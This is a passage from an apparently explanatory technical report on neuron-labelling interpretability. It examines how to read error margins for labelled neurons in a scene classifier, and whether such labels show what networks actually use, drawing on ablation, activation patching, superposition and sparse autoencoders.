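| Skyscraper (22, 26, 54, 63) | 13.1% | 89% | 59% | 14% | 52% |
| Crosswalk (1) | 28.2% | 94% | 74% | 24% | 45% |
| Buffet (62) | 32.7% | 95% | 78% | 28% | 45% |
| Central reservation (43) | 85.0% | 98% | 89% | 47% | 14% |

The claim is easiest to satisfy for the worst label. Neuron 43's error rate only has to be at most 85%, so the claim can hold even when central reservations are fairly rare. The group of four skyscraper neurons has by far the best margin of the four labels, but the claim holds for it only if skyscrapers appear in more than half of all pictures.

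### What happened on ADE20K

The researchers' own test on ADE20K photographs provides a rough check on the claim. The published percentages for "buffet" are consistent with 887 of the 1,050 photographs having no buffet, which leaves 163 that the crowd workers marked as showing one. The percentages also imply 229 false activations above the 20% threshold. At most 163 activations could have been correct, so at least 58% of detections were wrong (229 of at most 392).

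Part of the problem is that neuron 62 exceeded its limit on these photographs. But even if it had activated on exactly 12.374% of the 887 photographs, it would have produced about 110 false activations. At least 40% of detections would then have been wrong, more than three times the claimed maximum.

The crosswalk label has the same problem at the 40% threshold, the highest of the four that the street-corner photograph exceeds. The ADE20K figures are consistent with 77 false activations and 263 photographs marked as showing a crosswalk. Even if all 263 exceeded the threshold, about 23% of detections would be wrong, compared with the web margin of 1.5%. If fewer than half did, as on the web, about 37% or more would be wrong.

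These counts assume that the researchers used all 1,050 photographs. The count of 163 buffets also seems suspiciously high for a random sample of scenes. If the workers marked some buffets that weren't there, the true error rate for "buffet" was probably higher than 58%.

### How much an activation should change someone's mind

Another way to write Bayes' rule separates what the neuron contributes from what the user already knows:

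odds after activation = odds before activation × t ÷ f

For neuron 62 at the lowest threshold, t ÷ f is 2.6. If buffets appear in 5% of pictures, the odds that a picture shows one are 1 to 19. An activation raises those odds to 2.6 to 19, a probability of 12%. A user in a hotel dining room might start from even odds, and the same activation would raise the probability to 72%.

For central reservations, t ÷ f is only 1.12, so an activation of neuron 43 hardly changes the odds. Inactivity is more informative, because the neuron stays inactive on 4.5% of pictures with a central reservation and 15.0% of pictures without one. Inactivity therefore cuts the odds to about 30% of what they were. If a chart lists only detected concepts, users have to notice this evidence themselves.

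The strength of an activation also matters. A margin for activations above 40% of the maximum covers the whole range up to 100%, but a user usually has a single activation within it. About two thirds of the web false alarms for crosswalks above 40% had activations below 60%. The street-corner photograph, at 46%, is in this weaker part of the range, so the overall margin of 1.5% could easily make its detection look more reliable than it is.

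### What the chart should show

Each bar needs at least the activation threshold, the target rate at that threshold, an assumed base rate, and the number of images used to calculate each rate. ConceptLens could then state the result as counts. For buffets at the lowest threshold, with a base rate of 5%, it could display "Out of 100 pictures that activate this neuron, about 12 show a buffet" beside the bar. Users could change the base rate to suit their own pictures.

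It would be better still to estimate a probability from the activation itself. To do this, the researchers would need a set of photographs similar to those that users upload, with people recording whether each one shows the concept. A simple model called logistic regression could then turn an activation into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + βs))

Here s is the activation as a share of the neuron's maximum, and p is the probability that the concept is present. The fitting software chooses the α and β that make the recorded answers most likely. With invented values of α = −3 and β = 6, an activation at 46% of the maximum gives a probability of 44%, and one at 90% gives 92%. Photographs with an activation of zero need separate treatment, because a ReLU turns every negative total into zero. For these photographs, the software could use the share that show the concept as the probability.

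The researchers would then check the probabilities on photographs they hadn't used for fitting. If 200 photographs each had a predicted probability of about 44%, around 88 should show a crosswalk, though chance could plausibly produce 74 to 102. If only 50 showed one, the probabilities would be too high and the model would need correcting. The probabilities are calibrated when predicted and observed shares agree across the whole range.

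The display can be calibrated without being useful. If 10% of photographs show a crosswalk, a tool that gave 10% for every photograph would be perfectly calibrated, but it would ignore the neuron. Comparing Brier scores reveals this. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, so lower is better. Always predicting 10% scores 0.09, so the neuron is worth displaying only if predictions based on it score lower.

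### Using the probabilities on other photographs

A calibrated probability applies to photographs like those used to fit it. If only the base rate changes, a simple correction works:

new α = old α + log odds of new base rate − log odds of old base rate

Lowering the base rate from 50% to 5% reduces α by 2.94, which turns a probability of 72% into 12%, as in the buffet example.

The correction fails if the pictures without the concept also change, as they did for crosswalks between the web and ADE20K. The researchers would then need new photographs from the place where people plan to use the tool.

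Collecting annotations needn't be expensive. Those for the whole ADE20K test cost $875 before any platform fees. The researchers could have used them and the recorded activations to publish the share of wrong detections directly, though they would still have needed to improve the annotations and set some photographs aside for checking.

The probability could also come from a whole layer instead of one neuron. In the journal article, Dalal and colleagues trained classifiers to detect concepts from the activations of the whole layer. For 69 concepts found by concept induction, the linear classifiers averaged 91.5% accuracy on test images. Calibrating their outputs in the same way might give users a more reliable answer than the best single neuron, but the chart would no longer show what any one neuron does.

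### How people read error rates

The confusion in the buffet claim is very common, even among people who work with false-positive rates. In 1978, Ward Casscells and colleagues described to 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false-positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely it was that someone with a positive result had the disease.

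The correct answer is about 2%, assuming the test detects every case. Only 11 of the 60 gave it, while 27 answered 95%. Those 27 apparently reasoned that if the false-positive rate was 5%, a positive result would be wrong 5% of the time, the same inference as in the buffet claim. Arjun Manrai and colleagues repeated the question in Boston for a study published in 2014. Of the 61 people they asked, 14 answered correctly and 27 said 95%.

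Casscells and Manrai told their participants how common the disease was. ConceptLens users see a false-positive rate without a base rate, so even someone who knows Bayes' rule can't calculate from the chart how likely the image is to contain the concept.

Counts help, but most people still get this kind of problem wrong. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results of 35 articles in 2017 and found that, on average, about 4% of people solved it when they had percentages, compared with 24% when they had counts such as "42 of these 50 pictures". It would therefore be safer for ConceptLens to calculate and display the result than to list the inputs and leave the arithmetic to users.

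Even a good probability may not lead to better decisions. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) had people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI model. Showing the model's confidence in each prediction helped people judge when to trust it, but didn't make their final answers more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge that the model lacks. ConceptLens users have an advantage because they can usually see whether a photograph contains a buffet. They may have more trouble with unfamiliar objects or thousands of photographs, so a user study would be most useful in those cases.

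If a bar's length represents the error margin, the least reliable label has the longest bar, which many people would read as strong evidence. Bars that show the probability that the concept is present would avoid this confusion.

### What the margins are still good for

The margins correct a fault in earlier displays. Users could easily believe "central reservation" if a chart listed it without comment, and a figure of 85% beside the name is a clear warning. Leaving the base rate out of the margin also lets people with different collections combine the margin with their own base rates.

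A margin might also rank labels correctly when its exact value is wrong. In the published rates, the order of the 33 concepts on web pictures and their order on ADE20K have a rank correlation of 0.69 at the lowest threshold (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). This is reasonably good evidence that labels with many false alarms on one set of images tend to have many on the other. But the correlation drops to 0.46 above the 20% threshold and 0.19 above 40%, so the ranking is least consistent at high thresholds, where the margins look most impressive.

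Even a correct ranking of margins doesn't show which detections in a photograph are most likely to be right. Suppose that 2% of someone's street photographs show a skyscraper and 30% show a crosswalk. At the lowest threshold, the skyscraper group has the lower margin (13.1% against 28.2%) and so the shorter error bar. Yet 89% of its detections would be wrong, compared with 43% for crosswalks.

The margins are most reliable for ruling labels out. ConceptLens could reasonably leave "central reservation" off the chart when neuron 43 is only weakly active, instead of showing it with a warning.

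## Whether labelled neurons explain what the network does

An error margin describes what makes a neuron activate. Someone who asks why the scene classifier called a photograph a street also needs to know what the network does with that activation. For crosswalks and neuron 1, there are three claims to separate:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The neuron responds to crosswalks | Its activations on pictures with and without crosswalks |
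| The layer carries information about crosswalks | A classifier that detects crosswalks in new pictures using only the layer's activations |
| The network uses that information | A change in the network's output when someone changes the activations |

Labels and error margins address only the claim that a neuron responds to something. As Oikarinen and colleagues explain, most work on naming neurons also tries to approximate the step from input to activation and leaves out the step from activation to output.

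Experiments that change the input can show what activates a neuron without showing how the neuron affects the network's output. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image generator to remove the labelled object from photographs while keeping the rest of the scene. In their examples, the neuron's activation dropped to almost nothing, which is stronger evidence that the object activates the neuron than a correlation would be.

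### What the whole layer carries

To find out what a layer carries, researchers train a separate classifier on its activations. A linear one gives each of the 64 neurons a weight and adds up the results:

score = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v₆₄a₆₄ + c

If the score is above zero, the classifier predicts that the concept is present. Its weights form a concept activation vector (CAV). A concept activation region (CAR) allows a curved boundary instead of a flat one. This helps if, for example, a concept occurs with medium activations of a neuron but not with low or high ones, since no single cut-off could separate it.

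Dalal and colleagues trained both kinds for every candidate label from their three naming methods, including labels that had failed the earlier tests. They collected web images with and without each concept, recorded the 64 activations for each image, trained on 80% of the images and tested on the rest.

| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct concepts | 69 | 22 | 21 |
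| Mean test accuracy, linear (CAV) | 91.5% | 91.6% | 87.6% |
| Mean test accuracy, non-linear (CAR) | 91.5% | 92.6% | 88.9% |
| Concepts with at least 90% accuracy | 46 | 17 | 11 |

The curved boundary gave concept induction's labels no advantage on average, so a weighted sum of activations seems to be enough for them.

The researchers conclude that concept induction did best, but the differences don't support a ranking. They made six comparisons between methods, and the smallest p-value was 0.031, above the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.008 (0.05/6). They also compare the average for concept induction's 22 most accurate concepts, 96.0%, with the average for all 22 of CLIP-Dissect's. Picking the best third of any list raises its average, so a fair comparison would use only CLIP-Dissect's best seven.

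A bigger problem is that the accuracy doesn't depend on which neuron received the label. CLIP-Dissect wrongly labelled neuron 48 "bedroom", for example, but a classifier using all 64 activations can still detect bedrooms, which the network was trained to recognise. This explains how CLIP-Dissect could match concept induction here after only eight of its labels passed the test on individual neurons. The accuracies are good evidence that the layer carries information about many objects and scenes, but not that any label describes its neuron. Repeating the exercise with random words would show how much of the 92% comes from the naming methods.

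Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used a control of this kind in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which examined descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. For each description, they trained one classifier on the neurons whose descriptions were closest in meaning and another on the same number of random neurons from one layer. With one neuron, the F-measure was 0.60 for the matching neuron and 0.29 for a random one. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69, so almost any 16 neurons carried most of the information, whatever their descriptions.

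### An accurate label on an unused neuron

A layer can carry information that the rest of the network ignores. Researchers train a separate classifier to find this information, and the network's later layers may weight the same activations differently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many classifiers can be equally accurate while relying on different combinations of neurons, so accuracy can't show which combination the network uses, if it uses any.

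A small example shows how far apart the claims can be. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons and two outputs, "street" and "highway". Neuron A activates on every picture with a crosswalk and on no others, so its label has a target rate of 100% and an error margin of 0%. Neuron B responds to roads. For one photograph, the numbers are:

| | Activation | Weight to "street" | Weight to "highway" |
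|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A (crosswalk) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B (road) | 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The score for "street" is 0 × 5 + 1.2 × 3 = 3.6, and the score for "highway" is 2.4. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, called softmax, gives "street" a probability of 77%:

e^3.6 ÷ (e^3.6 + e^2.4) = 0.77

Setting neuron A to zero leaves this at 77%, while setting neuron B to zero changes it to 50%. Neuron A has a perfect label, and the layer carries perfect information about crosswalks, but the network does not use that information to produce its answer.

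A neuron with nonzero outgoing weights can also have no effect on the result, because only the differences between those weights matter. If neuron A had a weight of 0.7 to both outputs, each score would rise by 3.5 and the probability would still be 77%.

The scene classifier's 64 neurons feed directly into its ten outputs, so anyone with the trained network could see which outputs each labelled neuron raises or lowers by reading 640 weights. They could also calculate how much a neuron contributed to a single decision. If neuron 1 had weights of 0.3 to "street" and 0.1 to "highway", an activation of 5 would add 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 to the lead of "street" over "highway". If the total lead were 0.6, the network would have chosen "highway" without neuron 1. Neither the labels nor the margins use these weights, but ConceptLens could easily list the outputs that each neuron raises and lowers most.

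### When information and use come apart in a trained network

An activation in a deeper layer passes through more processing before it reaches the output, so no single outgoing weight shows its effect. Researchers have to change the activation and see how the output changes.

Huang and Chang (2025) did this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* with a vision transformer trained to count black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and represents each one with a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information for the final answer. The network counted perfectly on training and test images.

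The researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. They ran the network on a picture with two shapes, then on the same picture with one shape removed, and replaced the remaining shape's token in the second run with its token from the first. In the middle layers, this swap changed the network's answer from one to two, even though a linear classifier could recover the count only poorly from such tokens. In the final layers, the classifier was over 90% accurate, but the swap no longer changed the answer. Classifier accuracy on the CLS token also reached about 90% in the middle layers, well before the layers where swapping that token had any effect.

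The pattern held across 20 pairs of pictures, though with more shapes the swaps sometimes restored only part of the count. The task is very simple, but someone who relied on classifiers would have credited the final-layer tokens with a role they didn't have and overlooked the middle-layer tokens that mattered.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a similar mismatch in Chameleon-7B, a much larger model that handles text and images. A simple classifier identified a broad band of 16 early layers but could not single out layer 5, where the study had found that interventions had their effect.

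### Switching neurons off

The most common intervention is ablation, which fixes a neuron's activation at zero or at its average value. If an output then changes, the neuron was necessary for it on the images tested. Steering adjusts an activation, for example by raising it, to test whether this is enough to produce an output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that both results apply only to the conditions of the test, since another part of the network might compensate on different inputs.

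Early ablation studies seemed to disagree about whether neurons with clear meanings matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each neuron favoured one class of image:

selectivity = (mean for favoured class − mean for other classes) ÷ (mean for favoured class + mean for other classes)

A neuron with a mean activation of 6 for bathrooms and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. The researchers removed neurons one at a time and recorded how much the network's overall error rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the rise in error was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to raise the error less.

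Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measured how much removing neurons harmed the network's performance on each class separately. Their network sorted photographs into 365 scene types, and they studied the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer. They ranked the neurons by how much removing each one harmed the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

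| Neurons removed | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 neurons made the network almost unable to recognise ski resorts, but overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 neurons that mattered most to a class cut accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. The earlier *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) also found that removing a class's five most informative neurons cut its accuracy by about 28%, while removing random neurons made almost no difference.

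These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, who averaged the damage over all classes and so would have missed most of it. A neuron can also match a concept without being highly selective for one class. For example, a snow neuron may help the network recognise ski resorts, glaciers and mountain cabins, which lowers its selectivity. Bau and colleagues found that the neurons that best matched a concept tended to be important to many classes.

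But Bau and colleagues chose the important neurons first and then looked at their labels, so they showed that important neurons often have sensible labels. This doesn't imply that a neuron with a sensible label is important.

Ablating one neuron can also understate its role. If two neurons both respond to snow, removing either may do little harm because the other still carries the information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives this redundancy as a reason to distrust single-neuron ablation, and adds that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks did not need it, and some worked better with less of it. So a layer with few nameable neurons may work as well as one with many.

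### Recent tests of neuron descriptions

The clearest recent result comes from a network that solves sudoku puzzles. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes neurons in its final layer that respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, the researchers replaced the activations of the neurons for one cell with their average values. The probability of the correct digit in that cell dropped by 0.59 and its score before softmax fell by 11.4, while the score for the other cell rose by only 0.66. This is a stronger test than looking for any effect at all, because the description of the neurons correctly predicted which cell's score would change substantially and which would stay much the same.

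*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranked an image classifier's channels by how strongly they were associated with the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat. The researchers then removed 70% of the channels and tested the network on other pictures of the breed. The probability of the correct class was 0.61 when they removed the tail channels first, 0.88 when they removed them last, and 0.83 when they chose channels at random. The tail channels clearly mattered more than others. The probability of 0.83 after random removal also shows how redundant channels can be.

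*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for sound. Switching off 26 neurons associated with both classical music and jazz affected genre classification more than switching off random neurons did.

Results for language models are more mixed. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested 300 of GPT-4's highest-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. The neurons activated on 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of their activations were on such words. The researchers then built tasks that depended on the described concept. For a neuron described as responding to years, they could give the model "The year after 2023 is" and swap in the neuron's activation from a prompt with a different year. If the neuron passed on the year, the model's answer should change to fit the other prompt. The researchers found no evidence that the neurons played the roles their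 descriptions suggested.

Two studies had more success. *ADAG* (2026) automatically sorts neurons into groups and describes each group. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group described as "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off a "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most groups had little effect on their own. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adjusted a single neuron described as responding to "is" in sentences about state capitals. In most of its examples, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

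Much of this difference probably comes from how the studies selected neurons. Huang and colleagues started with neurons that had high-scoring descriptions and then looked for influence, while the 2026 studies started with influential neurons and then looked at their descriptions. The Kansas State labels are closer to Huang and colleagues' 2023 work, because the researchers chose them for how well they matched activations.

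Even when a neuron affects the output, a description of what activates it may not predict how. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a unit that activates on text about business competition and makes the model more likely to write about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". They tested descriptions of thousands of units in four language models. To test how well a description captured a unit's effect on the output, they raised the unit's activation, had the model write some text, and asked another model to use the description to pick that text out from two alternatives. Descriptions based on the words that the unit promotes generally did better on this test, and those based on activating inputs did better at predicting what activates the unit. The gaps reached 15 to 30 percentage points.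 Combining the two kinds usually worked best.

### Testing the crosswalk label

A similar test on the scene classifier would start by setting neuron 1 to zero and counting how many street photographs change class, using neurons with similar activation as controls. But a high count would show only that the network uses neuron 1. The neuron also activates on 28% of pictures without a crosswalk, so the network might be using it to detect road surfaces.

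To test whether crosswalks matter through this neuron, the researchers could combine image editing with activation patching:

1. Run the original photograph and record the probability of "street", say 90%.
2. Remove the crosswalk from the photograph with an image generator and run it again. Suppose the probability falls to 75%.
3. Run the edited photograph once more, but give neuron 1 its activation from the original. Suppose the probability rises to 85%.

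Removing the crosswalk lowered the probability by 15 percentage points, and restoring neuron 1 recovered ten of them, so about two thirds of the crosswalk's effect passed through that neuron. If step 3 had left the probability at 75%, the label could still be accurate, but it would not explain the network's answer. The test would need many photographs. It would also need edits that remove other objects of the same size, because the editing itself might affect the network.

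### Neurons with several meanings

A label also explains less if its neuron responds to other concepts. Such neurons, called polysemantic, can arise through superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that small networks can learn to do this when the features rarely occur together.

Suppose two neurons represent crosswalks, pianos and fences:

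| Picture shows | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 1 | 0 |
| Piano | 0 | 1 |
| Fence | 1 | 1 |
| Crosswalk and piano | 1 | 1 |

A later layer can distinguish the three features. Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 is 1 for a crosswalk and 0 for a fence. The sum of the two neurons minus 1 is 1 for a fence and 0 for a crosswalk or a piano alone. The system fails only when a crosswalk and a piano appear together, because they produce the same activations as a fence. Few photographs show both, so the network gains a third feature with few errors.

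The problem is worse for someone reading neuron 1. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pictures show a crosswalk and another 50 show a fence, and that neuron 1 activates on all of these and no others. Labelled "crosswalk", it has a target rate of 100% and an error margin of 50/950, or 5.3%. Both figures look excellent, but half of the neuron's activations are on fences. A low margin can therefore hide a second meaning if the other concept is also rare.

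A reviewer of the 2026 journal article suggested that the researchers discuss polysemantic neurons. The researchers replied that their analysis of neuron groups already captured polysemanticity implicitly, and that their main aim was to produce transparent explanations.

The reply is partly right. If four neurons all respond to skyscrapers but have different second meanings, requiring all four to be active filters out many of those second meanings. But users can't identify the crosswalks in the example this way, because that requires neuron 1 to be active and neuron 2 to be inactive. The researchers also combined only neurons with related labels, whereas the useful neuron to add here is labelled "piano". Users also can't learn from a group what the other meanings are.

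The published margins do contain possible cases, such as neuron 54, which kept both "skyscraper", with a target rate of 98.7%, and "hedgerow and hedge", with 91.2%. It also activates on about 70% of other pictures, so high rates for two unrelated labels could simply mean it responds to almost anything. Target rates at the higher thresholds would help show whether skyscrapers and hedges both activate it strongly.

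A neuron's meanings may also depend on how active it is. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) tests this in language models by changing a neuron only when its activation is in the range associated with a chosen concept. In a preliminary experiment, ordinary steering controlled the concept precisely but made the model much worse at predicting text. Steering only within the range gave similar control and worsened prediction much less. If image neurons behave this way, an error margin for all activations above 20% could mix several meanings, and a separate rate for each range would be more informative.

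### Sparse autoencoders

Another response to superposition is to stop treating the neuron as the unit to be named. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. With a as the list of activations and z as the list of features, a simple version is:

z = ReLU(Wa + b)

â = Vz + c

Training adjusts the weights W and V and the constants b and c to make the reconstruction â close to a while keeping few features active:

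loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the features in z)

A higher λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. In the example with two neurons, a suitable autoencoder would have three features:

- crosswalk = ReLU(neuron 1 − neuron 2)
- piano = ReLU(neuron 2 − neuron 1)
- fence = ReLU(neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1)

Each feature now has one meaning, though a picture with both a crosswalk and a piano still looks like a fence.

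Such features do have measurable effects. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues used descriptions to identify text from steered models, accuracy was about 66%, compared with 33% for guessing, for features from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its results. For features and neurons inside the layers, it was only 45% to 50%. All the neurons in the study came from inside the layers, so the higher figure doesn't show that features are better units than neurons.

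The same study found up to 29% of the features in some autoencoders were "dead", meaning no text in the reference collection activated them. The researchers activated 576 of 1,850 such features, mostly with very short prompts based on the words each feature promoted. Some features therefore appeared dead only because the collection lacked text that would activate them, but most stayed inactive.

Some evidence also suggests that autoencoders are sometimes unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found its state-capital neuron without one, and the neuron had a consistent effect across many prompts. Even with an autoencoder, a feature can carry information that the network does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) therefore separates the features that match what a classifier reads from those to which the model's output is sensitive. It intervenes on each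 group and uses random features as controls.

Researchers could calculate error margins for autoencoder features in the same way as for neurons, since each feature has an activation for every image. They would need to interpret the results more carefully, because features are rarely active. Suppose a feature labelled "crosswalk" activates on 50 of 10,000 images, and ten of those 50 are among the 100 images that show a crosswalk. The error margin is 40/9,900, or 0.4%, which is lower than almost any published margin for the scene classifier. But the label is poor, because the target rate is only 10% and the precision is only 20%. A feature this rare would have a low margin with almost any label, so researchers should always report a feature's target rate and precision with its margin.

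The autoencoder also leaves out whatever it fails to reconstruct, and the margins can't reveal how important that part is to the network's output.

### Labels and background bias in farm photographs

One practical reason to name neurons is to find out whether a network relies on the wrong things, such as the soil behind a diseased leaf. In the agricultural study of November 2026, Dalal and colleagues looked for a link between such bias and the number of neurons they could describe.

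They built on an earlier experiment in which networks trained on whole photographs had to classify patches of 20 by 20 pixels, cut from the centre or a corner and enlarged. Most patches showed little or none of the plant the network was supposed to recognise. If a network still beat chance, it must have learned from the background or other regularities in the collection.

The new study covered five of the collections. The researchers examined four CNN designs at three depths (mid, mid-deep and deep) and grouped the measured properties of the patches into families. For each layer, they chose 50 neurons whose activations varied a lot and correlated with the network's confidence. DL-Learner then searched 70% of the images for a combination of properties that separated strong from weak activations, using the group's usual 80% and 20% thresholds but leaving out patches with zero activation. The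 researchers tested the results on the remaining images.

A pairing of a neuron with a family of properties counted as validated if the Mann-Whitney test gave p < 0.05 and Cliff's delta was at least 0.33. The numbers fell at each stage:

| Stage | Neuron-feature pairs |
|---|---|
| Attempted | 105,000 |
| DL-Learner found a description | 77,027 |
| Tested on held-out images | 48,013 |
| Validated | 13,164 (27.4% of those tested) |

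With a cut-off of 0.05, chance alone would produce at most about 2,400 validated pairs, so most of the 13,164 are probably real associations.

The average validation rate falls from 40.2% at the mid layers to 26.9% at the mid-deep layers and 12.0% at the deep ones, partly because the researchers tested different properties at each depth. They asked a language model which families were worth testing at each depth, and so tested edges and Gabor filters, which measure directional texture, only at the mid layers. These two families had the highest rates, 64.5% and 60.9%. Tamura texture, which covers properties such as coarseness and contrast, was the only one of the three strongest families tested at every depth. Its rate fell from 55.2% to 46.6% and then 33.6%, a much gentler decline than the averages suggest.

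Networks with more background bias did not have higher validation rates:

| Collection | Patch accuracy | Chance | Points above chance | Validation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 91.1% | 50.0% | 41.1 | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 70.2% | 50.0% | 20.2 | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 33.6% | 20.0% | 13.6 | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 16.9% | 9.1% | 7.8 | 40.5% |
| Oxford-102 flowers | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.7 | 28.0% |

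The rank correlation between the last two columns is −0.1, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the two measures capture different things. But the result depends on how we measure bias. If we divide patch accuracy by chance instead of subtracting chance from it, Sugarcane has the most bias (1.86 times chance) and OpenSprayer the least (1.40 times), and the correlation becomes 0.9. Dividing isn't clearly better, since accuracy with two classes can never exceed twice chance. Five collections are too few to establish whether the two measures are related.

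The validation rates aren't fully comparable either. In WeedCrop, all but one of the 1,642 statistically significant pairs also had a large enough effect to count as validated. In Cassava, only 2,164 of 6,046 did. WeedCrop probably had too few suitable held-out images for weaker associations to reach significance, so its rate partly reflects the number of images available for testing.

There is also no strong reason to expect the two measures to match. The validation rate is the share of pairs that the chosen vocabulary can describe. A network could rely heavily on one background property through a few neurons and have a low rate. It could also have a high rate because hundreds of its neurons respond to background texture, even if it ignores them when it makes its decision. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their associations don't establish which properties influence the classification,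 and propose changing or removing properties to find out.

Counting labels is therefore a poor way to measure bias, but individual labels can still suggest where to look. If a neuron in a leaf-disease network responds to coarse soil texture, researchers can replace the soil in the photographs and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, they can repeat the test with that neuron's activation held fixed. If the diagnosis then stays the same, the neuron was passing on the bias; otherwise, the bias reaches the output by another route. The absence of a suspicious label is much weaker evidence, because the bias may involve something the vocabulary doesn't cover.

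### What larger networks would require

Searching for labels is not the main obstacle to using this approach on large transformers. The agricultural study limited each search to 60 seconds, so its 105,000 searches would take at most 1,750 hours on one processor. GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards, has about 300,000 neurons. At the same limit, one search per neuron would take up to 5,000 hours on one processor, or five hours on 1,000 processors.

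The data would be harder to provide. For a language model, someone would have to annotate individual words in context, with a vocabulary that covers grammar, facts and style as well as objects. If each label needed 200 test examples, as in the scene study, 300,000 labels would need 60 million examples. A language model could write and annotate them, as one did on a small scale for some of the news-story tests, but its mistakes would affect the labels and the error margins.

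Groups of neurons become unmanageable much sooner than single neurons, since 300,000 neurons form about 45 billion pairs. Researchers would have to use the network's behaviour to narrow the search, as *ADAG* does by grouping neurons that contribute to a particular answer.

Showing that a network uses a neuron also gets harder as the network grows. The scene classifier has one weight from each labelled neuron to each output, but in a large transformer an activation can pass through dozens of later layers, which may cancel it or compensate for its removal. Researchers therefore need to run interventions on many prompts, with controls. One shortcut, from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, uses a single matrix multiplication to estimate which words a unit promotes, but it works less well in early layers and only for effects that words can express.

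Reversing the Kansas State order would make sense for such networks. Researchers could start with an answer they want to explain, use interventions to find the few hundred neurons or features that affect it, and only then name them and estimate error margins. Most of the 300,000 neurons would stay unnamed, but the named units would be ones the network uses for that answer.
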